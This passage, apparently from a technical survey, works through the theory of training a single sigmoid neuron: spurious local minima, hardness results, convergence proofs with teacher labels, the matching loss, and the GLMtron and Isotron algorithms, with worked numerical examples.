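Sontag and Sussmann showed that the surviving minimum is not global by comparing it with the origin. Much better weights exist (bottom row). They keep the pre-activation at 1.35 on four of the five vectors and let it grow to about 18 on (1, 1, 1, −1, −1). This raises the error on that vector only from 3.75 to 4, and it allows a strongly negative pre-activation on the all-ones vector. To get from the surviving minimum to these weights, a student's loss would first have to increase, since the 45 examples contribute almost no gradient until its weights have changed a great deal.

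The rigorous part of the proof estimates this balance. Suppose the original loss curves upwards by at least C in every direction throughout a ball of radius r around its minimum, and the added loss has a gradient of at most A there. Then a local minimum remains inside the ball whenever Cr > 2A. As the number of repetitions p grows, the added gradient shrinks faster than the curvature, so the condition holds for large enough p. Their estimates first work at p = 15, with 3p = 45 copies of the opposing vector. The number 125 therefore depends partly on the method of proof, and they did not know whether much smaller binary examples exist.

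A valley of this kind remains under small changes to the loss, so labels slightly inside −1 and 1 also give a spurious minimum. The loss with a cut-off has one too, which explains why Sontag and Sussmann could not extend their positive theorem to non-separable data.

### One minimum per example

Two examples are enough to produce more than one local minimum if the inputs can be any real numbers. Auer and colleagues fit a logistic neuron with one weight to the input 10 with label 0.55 and the input 0.7 with label 0.25. They sum the squared errors without the factor 1/(2n), which rescales the loss but doesn't move its minima.

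The input 10 requires 10w = ln(0.55/0.45), so its best weight is 0.02. The input 0.7 requires 0.7w = −ln 3, so its best weight is −1.57. No single weight fits both. The errors at several weights are:

| Weight w | Error on input 10 | Error on input 0.7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.303 | 0.049 | 0.351 |
| −1.57 | 0.303 | 0.000 | 0.303 |
| −0.53 | 0.297 | 0.025 | 0.322 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
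| 1 | 0.203 | 0.175 | 0.377 |

The error has two minima, a good one very close to the best weight for input 10 and a bad one at −1.57. Between them, the error peaks at a weight of about −0.53. A student that starts at any weight below −0.53 ends up at the bad minimum, where its error is almost five times higher than at the good one.

Saturation creates the second valley. An input of 10 multiplies every change in the weight by ten, so the neuron's output rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as the weight moves from −0.5 to 0.5. Outside this range, the error on input 10 is almost constant. For weights below −0.5, it raises the error curve for input 0.7 by 0.3 without removing that curve's minimum.

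Auer and colleagues add further examples in the same way. Suppose a training set of one-dimensional inputs already has several minima at positive weights, and a new example has a huge input x₀. If the neuron outputs the desired label on the input 1 at weight w*, it fits the new example best at w*/x₀. This weight is extremely close to zero, and the old loss hardly changes over such a short distance, so the new example creates a minimum there. At the old minima the new example is saturated and adds only a constant, so they remain. By induction, n examples can have n minima, even if all n have the same label.

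The proof lets the inputs become arbitrarily large or, in another version, arbitrarily small, but the pair above shows that moderate sizes can suffice. Auer and colleagues proved the result for every combination of loss and activation that is continuous and bounded, apart from trivial cases. The squared loss qualifies with any continuous bounded activation, and boundedness matters more than the exact S-shape.

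### Exponentially many minima

With d weights the count grows much faster. Divide n examples into d equal groups, and let the inputs in group j be zero in every coordinate except the j-th. The weight w_j then affects only group j, and the loss is a sum of d separate functions of one weight each. The student is at a local minimum whenever each weight is at a minimum of its own function. If every function has ⌊n/d⌋ minima, where the brackets mean rounding down, there are

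⌊n/d⌋^d

local minima in all. Ten examples in two dimensions can produce 5² = 25. A hundred examples in fifty dimensions can produce 2⁵⁰, about a million billion. With a bias, Auer and colleagues still obtain ⌊n/(2d)⌋^d for common choices such as the logistic function with the squared loss.

The many local minima in this construction are harmful because they are usually much worse than the best one. Suppose we use the pair (10, 0.55) and (0.7, 0.25) in each of fifty coordinates and draw every starting weight from a standard normal distribution. Each weight starts to the left of the barrier at −0.53 with probability 0.30, so the chance that all fifty start to the right of it is 0.70⁵⁰, about two in a hundred million. Gradient flow typically ends with about fifteen weights at the bad minimum and a loss about twice the lowest possible.

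Safran and Shamir (2015) proved a statement of this type for a ReLU neuron in *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks*. The theorem of Auer and colleagues does not cover this case because ReLU is unbounded. Each coordinate has two examples, the input ½ with label √(2ε) and the input −1 with label 1, where ε is a small positive number. These give the loss two local minima, one on each side of the ReLU's corner at zero. For negative weights, the neuron outputs 0 on the input ½ and fits the input −1 exactly at w = −1, where the average squared error is ε. For positive weights, it outputs 0 on the input −1, and its lowest average squared error is ½, at w = 2√(2ε).

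If the starting distribution is the same in every direction, each weight is equally likely to start positive or negative, independently of the others. With d coordinates there are 2^d local minima, and the loss at each is the average of the coordinates' losses. Gradient descent can reach a loss of 1/8 or less only if no more than about a quarter of the weights start on the wrong side. Safran and Shamir bound the probability of this by e^(−d/16), which is 0.002 for d = 100 and negligible for d = 1,000. The best neuron has loss ε, which can be arbitrarily small. So, at least for ReLU, labels that are only slightly inconsistent can make almost every random start lead to a poor local minimum.

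They also found that this trap disappears when the single neuron is replaced by a layer of n ReLU neurons feeding one linear output, with the same training set. For each coordinate, it is enough that one of the n neurons starts with the right signs. The probability of starting in a region that contains weights at least as good as the best single neuron is then at least 1 − 2d(3/4)ⁿ. For d = 100, thirty neurons give more than 96%. This theorem describes the shape of the loss and does not prove that gradient descent finds those weights, because with several neurons descent may leave the region where it started. With a single neuron, gradient flow stays in its starting region, because each weight moves independently of the others and cannot cross the corner at zero.

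### The best neuron can be hard to find by any method

A loss with exponentially many minima is a problem for gradient descent but not necessarily for other algorithms. The loss on Auer and colleagues' training sets is easy to minimize, since one can plot it for each coordinate and pick the lowest point. Around the turn of the century, complexity theorists answered the separate question of whether a better algorithm could always find the best sigmoid neuron.

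A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. An algorithm is "fast" here if its running time grows no faster than some power of the input size. Nobody has found such an algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most experts think none exists.

*Training a Single Sigmoidal Neuron Is Hard* (Síma, 2002) considers a neuron with n inputs whose activation takes values between α and β and satisfies some natural conditions, which the logistic function meets. It shows that it is NP-hard to find weights whose total squared error on a given training set is within (β − α)² of the infimum, the lowest value that the error can approach. It is also NP-hard to get the average squared error within 5(β − α)²/(12n) of its infimum. For the logistic function β − α = 1, so the allowed excess in the total is 1, the squared error from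 getting one example completely wrong. An earlier version, *Minimizing the Quadratic Training Error of a Sigmoid Neuron Is Hard*, covered only the logistic function.

The tolerance for the average shrinks as the number of inputs grows, and is about 0.004 with 100 inputs. The theorem therefore does not rule out an efficient algorithm that always gets within, say, 0.01 of the best average error for neurons with many inputs. For neurons with a hard threshold, *Robust Trainability of Single Neurons* proves a result about relative accuracy. No polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the best neuron to within a constant factor unless RP = NP, which most experts also think is false.

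These theorems all concern worst-case training sets. Hush (1999) gives a related hardness result in *Training a Sigmoidal Node Is Hard*, but points out that it does not rule out methods that succeed with high probability, and takes this as a reason to try randomized algorithms. Hardness for random inputs, such as Gaussian ones, needs different proofs, which came two decades later.

### Labels that no neuron can fit

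None of the sigmoid training sets with bad minima is realizable. Sontag and Sussmann's examples require opposite outputs on the same input, and Auer and colleagues' two examples require two different values of one weight. The separable sets aren't realizable either, because a neuron can separate two classes by getting the signs right without producing the exact labels. In the example with inputs at 0, 1 and 10, no straight line takes the values −1.1, 1.1 and 1.1 at those points, and in the example with (−4, 1) and (1, 0), no finite weights produce the labels of 1.

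These conflicts are necessary for spurious minima, because Auer and colleagues proved that exact labels from a teacher with an increasing activation rule them out. Exact labels also make the teacher easy to compute. If a logistic teacher outputs y on x, then ln(y/(1 − y)) = v·x, so each example gives one linear equation for v, and solving enough of them recovers the teacher without gradient descent.

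Real data lie between exact teacher labels and deliberately contradictory ones, and little can be inferred from these constructions about how often real data produce bad minima. Auer and colleagues left open whether the number of minima grows exponentially for any natural data. Their training sets use separate examples for each weight, and Sontag and Sussmann's 45 opposing examples all have the same input, on which the student is completely saturated. Gaussian inputs never all saturate the student at once, so it is much harder to keep a large error in the flat part of the sigmoid.

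## 1995: one minimum when a teacher exists

Auer and colleagues construct training sets whose loss has ⌊n/d⌋^d local minima, then end their 1995 paper with a theorem about the case where a teacher with an increasing activation produced every label exactly. In that case, the loss never decreases along any straight line leading away from the teacher's weights. The proof takes a few lines, and the inequality behind it can also be used to prove that gradient descent reaches the teacher.

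### Moving away from the teacher

For any weight vector w, suppose the student's weights are v + a(w − v) with a ≥ 0. They equal the teacher's weights v at a = 0 and move in a straight line through w at a = 1. The theorem states that if σ never decreases and every label is σ(v·x), then the training loss never decreases as a grows.

To prove this, take one example x at a time. The student's pre-activation on x is v·x + a(w − v)·x. As a increases from 0, it starts at the teacher's pre-activation and moves in one direction at a constant rate, or stays put if w − v is perpendicular to x. Since σ never decreases, the student's output also moves in only one direction, starting from the label. The squared error on this example therefore starts at zero and never decreases. The total loss is a sum of these errors, so it never decreases either, which proves the theorem.

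The proof uses no derivatives, and it works for any loss that does not fall as the output moves further from the label. In the proof, the teacher provides one weight vector at which every example has its lowest possible error.

Take the teacher v = (2, −1) with the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) again. The student at w = (−3, 4) was at a minimum if only its second weight could change. On the line from v to w, the pre-activation on (1, 1) stays at 1, so the error there stays at zero. The pre-activation on (1, 0) falls from 2 to −3, and the loss rises steadily from 0 to 0.174. Moving the student from w straight towards v therefore reduces its loss.

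### The inequality for the gradient

Gradient descent doesn't know where v is, so we need a statement about the gradient. Take the dot product of ∇F(w) with w − v, which we write with angle brackets. Each input x in the gradient becomes (w − v)·x, and the result is

⟨∇F(w), w − v⟩ = E[(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x)) (w·x − v·x) σ'(w·x)]

Every term in this average is non-negative. The first two factors never have opposite signs, because the student's output is at least as high as the teacher's when its pre-activation is higher, and no higher when its pre-activation is lower. The third factor is the slope of a function that never decreases, so it is also non-negative.

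Wu (2022) draws two conclusions from this inequality in *Learning a Single Neuron for Non-monotonic Activation Functions*. First, the left side, ⟨∇F(w), w − v⟩, is the rate at which the loss changes as the student moves away from v along a straight line, so the inequality gives another proof of the 1995 theorem. Second, under gradient flow, the squared distance to the teacher, ‖w − v‖², changes at the rate −2⟨∇F(w), w − v⟩, so it never increases.

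In the earlier example, the first gradient step from (0, 0) moved the second weight in the wrong direction but still brought the student closer to v. The inner product at (0, 0) is 0.124, which is positive because the first weight's positive contribution is larger than the second weight's negative one. The input (1, 0) contributes 0.095 and (1, 1) contributes 0.029.

The terms are non-negative for each input separately, so the argument also applies to stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Frei and colleagues proved that with exact labels, bounded inputs and a small enough step, no SGD step increases the distance to v, whichever input it uses.

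### Stationary points

Suppose the activation's slope is positive everywhere, as it is for the logistic function, tanh and erf. If the gradient is zero at some w, the inner product is also zero. An average of non-negative terms is zero only if essentially every term is zero, and since σ' is positive, this requires w·x = v·x. The student then matches the teacher's output on essentially every input, so its loss is zero. Every finite stationary point is therefore a global minimum, and if the inputs span the whole space, the only one is v.

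A strictly increasing activation is not quite enough for this argument, because its slope can still be zero at some point. For example, tanh(z³) is strictly increasing but has zero slope at z = 0, contrary to a remark by Frei and colleagues that the derivative of such a function is never zero. A student with this activation and zero weights has a zero gradient on every input even though its loss is positive, so gradient descent started there never moves. ReLU has a larger problem, because its loss can be flat over a whole region.

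All of this also holds for a finite training set with exact labels, however few examples it has. Wu notes that a strictly monotonic neuron can have many bad stationary points when the number of examples is small compared with the number of weights. Such points can occur only if the labels are noisy or the slope is zero somewhere.

If there are too few examples to span the space, many weight vectors fit the labels perfectly. They form a flat set through v, since adding a vector perpendicular to all the inputs leaves the outputs on them unchanged. Every gradient is a linear combination of the inputs, so gradient descent never changes the part of w perpendicular to them.

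### A convergence proof that excludes sigmoids

A single stationary point does not by itself guarantee that gradient descent reaches it. The student's weights could grow without bound while the gradient shrinks towards zero, or they could approach v ever more slowly.

Yehudai and Shamir prove a convergence rate under the strong assumption that the slope of the activation is at least some γ > 0 at every pre-activation. They also assume that the inputs span the space, meaning that λ, the smallest value of E[(u·x)²] over all vectors u of length 1, is positive.

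If the slope is at least γ, the residual is at least γ times as large as the difference between the two pre-activations. The factor σ'(w·x) is also at least γ. Substituting both into the identity gives

⟨∇F(w), w − v⟩ ≥ γ² E[((w − v)·x)²] ≥ γ²λ‖w − v‖²

The gradient therefore always has a component pointing away from v, and this component is at least proportional to the distance. With a small enough step size η, the squared distance shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ηγ²λ at every step, from any starting point. (The printed theorem omits a square on the initial distance, but the proof supplies it.)

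No sigmoid satisfies the assumption, because a function whose slope is at least γ everywhere must rise without limit. Leaky ReLU satisfies it because its slope on the negative side is small but positive. Yehudai and Shamir point out that the slope of a sigmoid has a positive lower bound on any bounded interval. We can therefore use their proof for sigmoids if we show that the student's pre-activations stay in such an interval throughout training.

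### Keeping the student in a bounded interval

Suppose that every input has length at most B and that the activation's slope is at most L, which is 1/4 for the logistic function. One gradient step changes the squared distance as follows:

‖w_(t+1) − v‖² = ‖w_t − v‖² − 2η⟨∇F(w_t), w_t − v⟩ + η²‖∇F(w_t)‖²

The second term on the right reduces the distance, but the third could increase it. To compare them, write r for the residual on one input and m for the difference w·x − v·x. The two have the same sign, and r is at most L times as large as m, so r² ≤ L·r·m. The squared length of an average vector is at most the average squared length, which gives

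‖∇F(w)‖² ≤ E[r² σ'(w·x)² ‖x‖²] ≤ L²B² E[r m σ'(w·x)] = L²B²⟨∇F(w), w − v⟩

The gradient can therefore be large only where it also has a large component away from v. If η is at most 1/(L²B²), the third term cancels at most half of the second, and

‖w_(t+1) − v‖² ≤ ‖w_t − v‖² − η⟨∇F(w_t), w_t − v⟩

Frei and colleagues prove that, for the same range of step sizes, the distance never increases. Their proof does not use γ, so it covers sigmoids.

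A student that starts at distance D from v stays within distance D. Its weight vector is never longer than ‖v‖ + D, so its pre-activations always lie between −Z and Z, where Z = B(‖v‖ + D). The teacher's pre-activations lie in the same interval. Now let γ be the smallest slope of σ on this interval, which is positive. Yehudai and Shamir's inequality holds at every point the student visits, and combining it with the last formula gives

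‖w_(t+1) − v‖² ≤ (1 − ηγ²λ) ‖w_t − v‖²

Gradient descent on the population loss therefore converges geometrically to the teacher from every finite starting point. *Leveraging Non-uniformity in First-order Non-convex Optimization* (2021) uses a different method to prove a rate that is also geometric for a sigmoid neuron with squared loss, improving on an earlier guarantee of 1/√t.

The bound on the gradient also allows much larger steps than Yehudai and Shamir's theorem, which requires η to be below a multiple of λγ². The limit on η here is 1/(L²B²), which does not depend on γ or λ and equals 16 for a logistic neuron with inputs of length at most 1.

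### Near and far starts

The contraction factor depends heavily on the starting point because γ is the sigmoid's slope at the far end of the interval. For the logistic function, γ is σ'(Z), roughly e^(−Z). Suppose the inputs have length 1 and are spread evenly over all directions in ten dimensions, so λ = 1/10. Suppose also that the teacher's weights have length 1 and the step size is 16.

| Starting distance from v | Z | γ | Factor for squared distance, per step | Steps that guarantee a tenfold smaller distance |
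|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.105 | 0.982 | about 260 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.0025 | 1 − 0.0000097 | about 470,000 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.000045 | 1 − 0.0000000033 | about 1.4 billion |

The first row covers a student whose weights all start at zero. The guarantee there is usable, but the one in the last row has little practical value.

These numbers are pessimistic. The interval gets shorter as the student approaches v, and recomputing γ along the way reduces the three step counts to about 120, 24,000 and 36 million. The interval also allows for an input that points exactly along the student's weights, but in ten dimensions a student with weights of length 9 typically has a pre-activation of about 9/√10, or 2.8, where the slope is more than a thousand times γ.

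The factor γ² also makes the bound pessimistic. One γ bounds the slope and the other bounds the residual, but a student on a plateau far from the teacher usually has a large residual. With the single input 1, teacher weight 2 and student weight −6, the inner product is 0.0173, while the lower bound, with γ = σ'(6), is only 0.0004. Near a saturated teacher, both factors are small, and γ² correctly describes the speed of the last stage of training.

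Frei and colleagues track the loss instead of the distance, which removes one γ. On each input r·m is at least r²/L, so the identity also gives

⟨∇F(w), w − v⟩ ≥ (2γ/L) F(w)

The squared distance starts at D² and can't go below zero, which limits the sum of the inner products over all steps. So at least one of the first T steps must have a loss of at most LD²/(2ηγT). For the start at distance 5, this guarantees a loss of 0.01 or less within about 7,900 steps. This bound grows faster than the geometric bound as the target loss shrinks, since halving the target doubles the number of steps, but it doesn't depend on λ.

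Even so, a sigmoid student that starts far out on a plateau can take exponentially long to escape, and a different proof would not change this. Gradient descent with a constant step size is still guaranteed to reach the teacher eventually.

Unbounded inputs, such as Gaussian ones, are harder to handle because no finite interval contains all the pre-activations. Frei and colleagues ignore very long inputs, which are so rare that they add little to the loss. If the chance of a long input falls off exponentially with its squared length, the number of steps gradient descent needs is polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the target loss. If it falls off only as a power of the length, the number of steps can be exponential in 1/ε for a sigmoid.

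### A weaker property than convexity

The inequality with F(w) on the right side has become a standard condition in non-convex optimization. Ma (2021), in *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?*, calls it weak quasi-convexity, and *Accelerated Stochastic Optimization Methods under Quasar-convexity* (2023) calls it quasar-convexity and gives the teacher-labelled neuron as an example. A loss with minimum value zero at v has this property if, for some κ between 0 and 1 and for every w,

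⟨∇F(w), w − v⟩ ≥ κF(w)

A convex loss satisfies the condition with κ = 1. For the logistic neuron in the table, κ = 2γ/L is 0.84 within distance 1 of the teacher, 0.02 within distance 5 and 0.0004 within distance 9. When κ is 0.02, the slope of the loss towards v may be as little as a fiftieth of the average slope over the whole distance to v.

The condition is useful for designing algorithms as well as proving convergence. *Continuized Acceleration for Quasar Convex Functions in Non-Convex Optimization* (2023) shows that single neurons with logistic, ReLU and leaky ReLU activations satisfy it under mild assumptions on the inputs. It then proves that a method with momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous one, improves on plain gradient descent for such losses.

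Experiments with teacher-labelled neurons also treat the sigmoid as slower to train. *Minimisation of Quasar-Convex Functions Using Random Zeroth-Order Oracles* (2025) uses 1,000 Gaussian inputs in 50 dimensions and starting weights close to zero, and runs the sigmoid for 20,000 iterations and ReLU and leaky ReLU for 6,000. The teacher's weights are drawn from a standard Gaussian, so the weight vector has length about 7 and many of the teacher's outputs are saturated.

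Weak quasi-convexity does not imply quasi-convexity, which requires the set of weights below any given loss to be convex. The 1995 theorem guarantees only that such a set contains the line segment from v to each of its points. In the example by Hazan and colleagues, the loss has a ridge at (2, 2), between (3, 1) and (1, 3). The segment from (3, 1) to (1, 3) does not pass through the teacher at (1, 1), so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The loss rises all the way along the line from (1, 1) through (2, 2).

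### Noisy labels and missing teachers

Zero-mean noise in the labels doesn't change the shape of the population loss, so the identity still holds. Ma uses this to prove that the population loss for a noisy teacher has a unique local minimum at v. On a finite training set, each example's noise adds a positive or negative term to the inner product, so the argument no longer guarantees that every step reduces the distance to v.

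Without a teacher, the argument fails at its first step, because no weight vector gives every label. In the one-weight example by Auer and colleagues with the inputs 10 and 0.7, the good minimum is close to 0.02, so we use that in place of v and put the student at −1. The input 10 contributes only +0.0003 to the inner product, because the student is almost saturated there. The input 0.7 contributes −0.0130, because its own best weight is −1.57. The total is negative, so a gradient step moves the student away from the good minimum and towards the bad one.

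## 1995 to 2015: three ways around the flat regions

The student at −1 moved towards the bad minimum because the factor σ'(w·x) was so small that the student's large error on the input 10 added almost nothing to the gradient. Between 1995 and 2015, researchers found three ways to keep this factor from stalling or misdirecting a student. They built a loss whose gradient doesn't contain the factor, left the factor out of the update, or used only the gradient's direction.

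### A loss built from the activation

The factor σ' enters the gradient through the chain rule, so a different loss can cancel it. We want a loss whose derivative with respect to the pre-activation z is just the residual, σ(z) − y, and integration gives one. Helmbold, Kivinen and Warmuth, in *Worst-case Loss Bounds for Single Neurons*, define the matching loss of a strictly increasing activation, for a label y and an output ŷ, as

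M(y, ŷ) = ∫ (σ(z) − y) dz, with z running from σ⁻¹(y) to σ⁻¹(ŷ)

Here σ⁻¹(y) is the pre-activation at which the neuron would output y. The integral is the area between the activation's curve and a horizontal line at height y, from σ⁻¹(y) to the student's pre-activation. It is zero when ŷ = y and positive otherwise.

Write M(w) for the matching loss averaged over the inputs. Differentiating once and then again gives

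∇M(w) = E[(σ(w·x) − y) x]

∇²M(w) = E[σ'(w·x) xxᵀ]

The curvature of the matching loss along a direction u is E[σ'(w·x)(u·x)²]. This is never negative when the activation is increasing, so the Hessian is positive semidefinite and the loss is convex. The squared loss can curve downwards because its second derivative contains the residual times σ'', a term the matching loss doesn't have. The labels don't appear in the matching loss's Hessian, so the loss is convex even when the labels contradict each other.

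For the logistic function, the matching loss is cross-entropy. The integral of σ(z) is ln(1 + e^z), so up to a constant that doesn't depend on the weights, the matching loss is ln(1 + e^z) − yz. Substituting z = ln(ŷ/(1 − ŷ)) turns this into

−y ln ŷ − (1 − y) ln(1 − ŷ)

For a neuron without an activation, the matching loss is the squared loss. Helmbold and colleagues note that this is not true for any bounded activation. This is because the squared loss has derivative (σ(z) − y)σ'(z), which equals the residual σ(z) − y only if the slope σ' is 1 everywhere.

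With input 1, teacher weight 2 and student weight −6, the gradient of the matching loss is 0.002 − 0.881, or about −0.88. The squared loss has a gradient of −0.0022 there, about 400 times smaller in magnitude. Gradient flow on the matching loss moves the weight at speed σ(v) − σ(w), and integrating as before gives these times:

| Start | End | Time, squared loss | Time, matching loss |
|---|---|---|---|
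| −10 | 0 | about 25,000 | 13 |
| −6 | 0 | about 480 | 8 |
| 0 | 1.9 | about 160 | 23 |
| 1.9 | 1.99 | about 200 | 22 |
| 6 | 2.1 | about 3,900 | 55 |

With the matching loss, the escape time far from the teacher grows in proportion to the distance, whereas with the squared loss it grows exponentially. A saturated teacher still slows the end of training, but less, because the curvature at the minimum is σ'(v) rather than σ'(v)². For a teacher weight of 5, the remaining distance falls by a factor of e about every 150 time units instead of every 22,600. The gap is a little smaller when counted in steps, because gradient descent on the squared loss tolerates steps about four times longer.

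The matching loss also corrects the student with weight −1 in the example by Auer and colleagues. The input 10 contributes 10 × (0.00005 − 0.55), or about −5.5, to the gradient, and the input 0.7 contributes only 0.06. Gradient descent therefore increases the weight towards the loss's only minimum at 0.013, which is very close to the good minimum of the squared loss.

### A guarantee for any sequence of labels

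Helmbold and colleagues use convexity to prove a bound that assumes nothing about the labels. Examples arrive one at a time. The neuron predicts each label before seeing it, then takes one gradient step on that example's matching loss. Suppose that every input has length at most X, the activation's slope is at most Z, the weights start at zero, and the step size is 1/(2X²Z). Then for every fixed weight vector u and every sequence of examples,

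total loss of the student ≤ 2 × (total loss of u) + 2‖u‖²X²Z

For a logistic neuron with inputs of length at most 1, the last term is ½‖u‖², however long the sequence.

The proof tracks the squared distance from the student w to u. Let M(w) and M(u) be the two losses on the current example and g the gradient of M at w. One step reduces the squared distance by 2η⟨g, w − u⟩ − η²‖g‖². Convexity gives ⟨g, w − u⟩ ≥ M(w) − M(u). The length of g is at most X times the residual. Because the activation's slope is at most Z, the area M(w) is at least the squared residual divided by 2Z. Hence ‖g‖² ≤ 2X²Z M(w). With η = 1/(2X²Z), the squared distance falls by at least η(M(w) − 2M(u)), so the step brings the student closer to u whenever its loss is more than twice that of u. Summing over the steps gives the bound.

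### What the convex loss gives up

When a teacher with weights v produces the labels, with or without zero-mean noise, v minimizes both the matching loss and the squared loss in the population. For the matching loss, this follows because the gradient at w = v is E[(σ(v·x) − y)x] = 0.

When no neuron fits the labels, the two losses can be lowest at different weights. Take ten copies of the input 1 with label 0.881, which the weight 2 fits, and one corrupted example with input 10 and label 0. The squared loss is lowest at about w = 2, where the ten good examples have no error. The matching loss is lowest at w = −0.044, where the neuron outputs 0.49 on the good examples and the total squared error is 1.69. At w = 2, the corrupted example adds about 1 to the squared loss but about 20 to the matching loss, because cross-entropy grows in proportion to the pre-activation. The flat regions that trap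 a student therefore also limit the influence of a bad example on the squared loss.

Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *Agnostically Learning Single-Index Models using Omnipredictors* that this damage is limited. They bound the squared error of a neuron that minimizes the matching loss, even when the labels are arbitrary.

The matching loss cancels σ' only for the output neuron. In a deeper network, each hidden neuron still multiplies the gradient by its own σ'. Helmbold and colleagues thought their bounds were unlikely to extend to several layers.

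### Dropping the slope from the update

Another group of researchers arrived at almost the same update from the perceptron. The perceptron's rule adds to the weights each input times its error, with no slope, since a hard threshold has no useful one. Kakade, Kanade and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Learning of Generalized Linear and Single Index Models with Isotonic Regression*, apply this rule to a neuron with a known activation. Their algorithm, GLMtron, starts at w₁ = 0 and repeats

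w_(t+1) = w_t + (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − σ(w_t·xᵢ)) xᵢ

As Gollakota and colleagues point out, this is gradient descent with step size 1 on the matching loss. GLMtron adds a proof that uses the squared error to measure progress and requires only that the activation is known, never decreases, and has slope at most 1. The activation may have corners and completely flat stretches, which rule out the arguments for plain gradient descent. The slope limit is only a choice of scale, because we can halve the slope of an activation and double the weights without changing any output.

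Inputs have length at most 1 and labels lie between 0 and 1. The proof is shortest when the labels are exact, the case that Kakade, in *The Perceptron for Generalized Linear Models and Single Index Models*, works through in lecture notes. Write rᵢ for the student's residual on example i and mᵢ for the difference w_t·xᵢ − v·xᵢ. One step changes the squared distance to the teacher by

‖w_t − v‖² − ‖w_(t+1) − v‖² = (2/n) Σᵢ rᵢmᵢ − ‖(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ‖²

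As in the proof for the squared loss, rᵢ and mᵢ have the same sign. The slope is at most 1, so rᵢmᵢ ≥ rᵢ², and the first term is at least twice the mean squared residual. The second term is at most the mean squared residual, because the inputs have length at most 1. So every step reduces the squared distance to the teacher by at least the current mean squared residual.

The squared distance starts at ‖v‖² and cannot go below zero. The mean squared errors of all the steps therefore add up to at most ‖v‖², so one of the first T steps has an error of at most ‖v‖²/T. The inner-product identity for the squared loss gives a similar sum, but each term includes a factor σ'(w·x), which can be tiny.

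A logistic neuron's slope is at most 1/4, so the same proof allows a step size of 4 and makes each step sixteen times as effective. It guarantees a loss (half the mean squared error) of 0.01 within about 80 steps from a distance of 5 and about 250 from a distance of 9. For plain gradient descent on the squared loss, with a teacher of length 1, the bound was 7,900 steps from a distance of 5 and would be about 1.4 million from a distance of 9.

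Zero-mean noise in the labels adds one term to the bound on each step's progress. Let ν be the length of the average noise vector, (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − σ(v·xᵢ))xᵢ, which shrinks like 1/√n, and let W ≥ 1 be an upper bound on the length of v. Kakade and colleagues prove that each step reduces the squared distance to v by at least ε̂ − 5Wν, where ε̂ is the mean squared difference between the student's and the teacher's outputs on the training inputs. The student moves closer to v as long as ε̂ exceeds 5Wν. Once it doesn't, further progress isn't guaranteed, so the theorem shows only that some step within the first O(W√n) has a small error. They suggest finding that step by comparing errors on held-out examples.

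The excess error over the teacher is of order W/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, and does not depend on the number of inputs. But the constants in the proof are loose. For W = 5 and 95% confidence, a million examples guarantee only that ε̂ falls to about 0.13.

### Fitting the activation as well

GLMtron simplifies Isotron, an algorithm for a harder problem. *The Isotron Algorithm* (Kalai and Sastry, 2009) treats the activation as unknown, except that it never decreases and has slope at most G. Isotron alternates between two steps. First, it computes the pre-activations with the current weights and finds the nondecreasing function u_t of them that best fits the labels in squared error. Then it makes the GLMtron update with u_t in place of σ.

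Finding the best nondecreasing function is an old statistical problem called isotonic regression. The Pool Adjacent Violators algorithm solves it by sorting the examples by pre-activation and starting with each example as a separate pool. Whenever a pool has a higher average label than the next one, the algorithm merges the two, until the averages are in order. If the labels in that order are 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, it merges the middle two, and the fitted outputs are 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The algorithm takes O(n log n) time for n examples.

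For exact labels and a teacher with ‖v‖ ≤ 1, Kalai and Sastry prove that the mean squared errors of all the rounds add up to at most G². Their proof rests on two inequalities, in which e_t is the mean squared error in round t:

w_(t+1)·v ≥ w_t·v + e_t/G

‖w_(t+1)‖² ≤ ‖w_t‖² + e_t

Let S be the sum of the errors so far. The weights start at zero, so w·v is at least S/G and the length of w is at most √S. Since v has length at most 1, w·v is at most the length of w. So S/G ≤ √S, which gives S ≤ G².

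Both inequalities depend on properties of isotonic regression. The residuals yᵢ − u_t(w_t·xᵢ) sum to zero within each pool, because the fitted value is the pool's average. The sum of all the residuals, each weighted by its pre-activation w_t·xᵢ, cannot be positive, because otherwise adding a small positive multiple of the pre-activation to u_t would give a better fit that still never decreases.

With noisy labels, the proof needs a new set of examples in every round, because an unrestricted nondecreasing function can jump to follow the noise. L-Isotron, introduced by Kakade and colleagues, removes this requirement by allowing only functions with slope at most 1. If its bound on excess error is not to depend on the number of inputs, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/4), so 16 times as much data halves it. The same increase cuts GLMtron's bound to a quarter.

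They compared L-Isotron with Isotron on artificial data with 400 inputs, of which only the first affects the label, and 600 examples, each labelled 0 or 1 at random according to its true probability. On a scale where always predicting the average label has an error of 1, L-Isotron's error was 0.34 and Isotron's was 0.53. When the true probability was one half, Isotron tended to fit the observed label instead.

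On five real data sets, the algorithms did about as well as standard methods. GLMtron tied with logistic regression on one and did slightly worse on the other four, with the largest gap on wine quality (an error of 0.81 against 0.73). L-Isotron did better than logistic regression on concrete strength (0.35 against 0.39) but worse on wine quality (0.78 against 0.73). These results suggest that the algorithms can perform reasonably well without the theory's assumptions, but they don't show a practical advantage over ordinary regression.

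With Isotron, Kalai and Sastry also aim only to predict the teacher's outputs accurately, not to recover the teacher itself. The teacher cannot be identified from data, because doubling the weights and stretching the activation sideways by a factor of two leaves every output the same.

Both ideas are still in use. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) uses a convex surrogate loss to learn neurons with monotone activations. *Omnipredicting Single-Index Models with Multi-Index Models* (2024) extends variants of Isotron to arbitrary labels.

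### Keeping the direction and ignoring the length

Normalized gradient descent leaves the squared loss alone and changes only the length of the step. It divides the gradient by its own length before stepping:

w_(t+1) = w_t − η ∇F(w_t)/‖∇F(w_t)‖

Every step has length η, whether the loss around the student is nearly flat or steep. With input 1, teacher weight 2 and η = 0.1, a student weight that starts at −10 reaches 0 in 100 steps. Near 2 it keeps jumping by 0.1 and cannot settle, so the algorithm returns the best weights it has visited.

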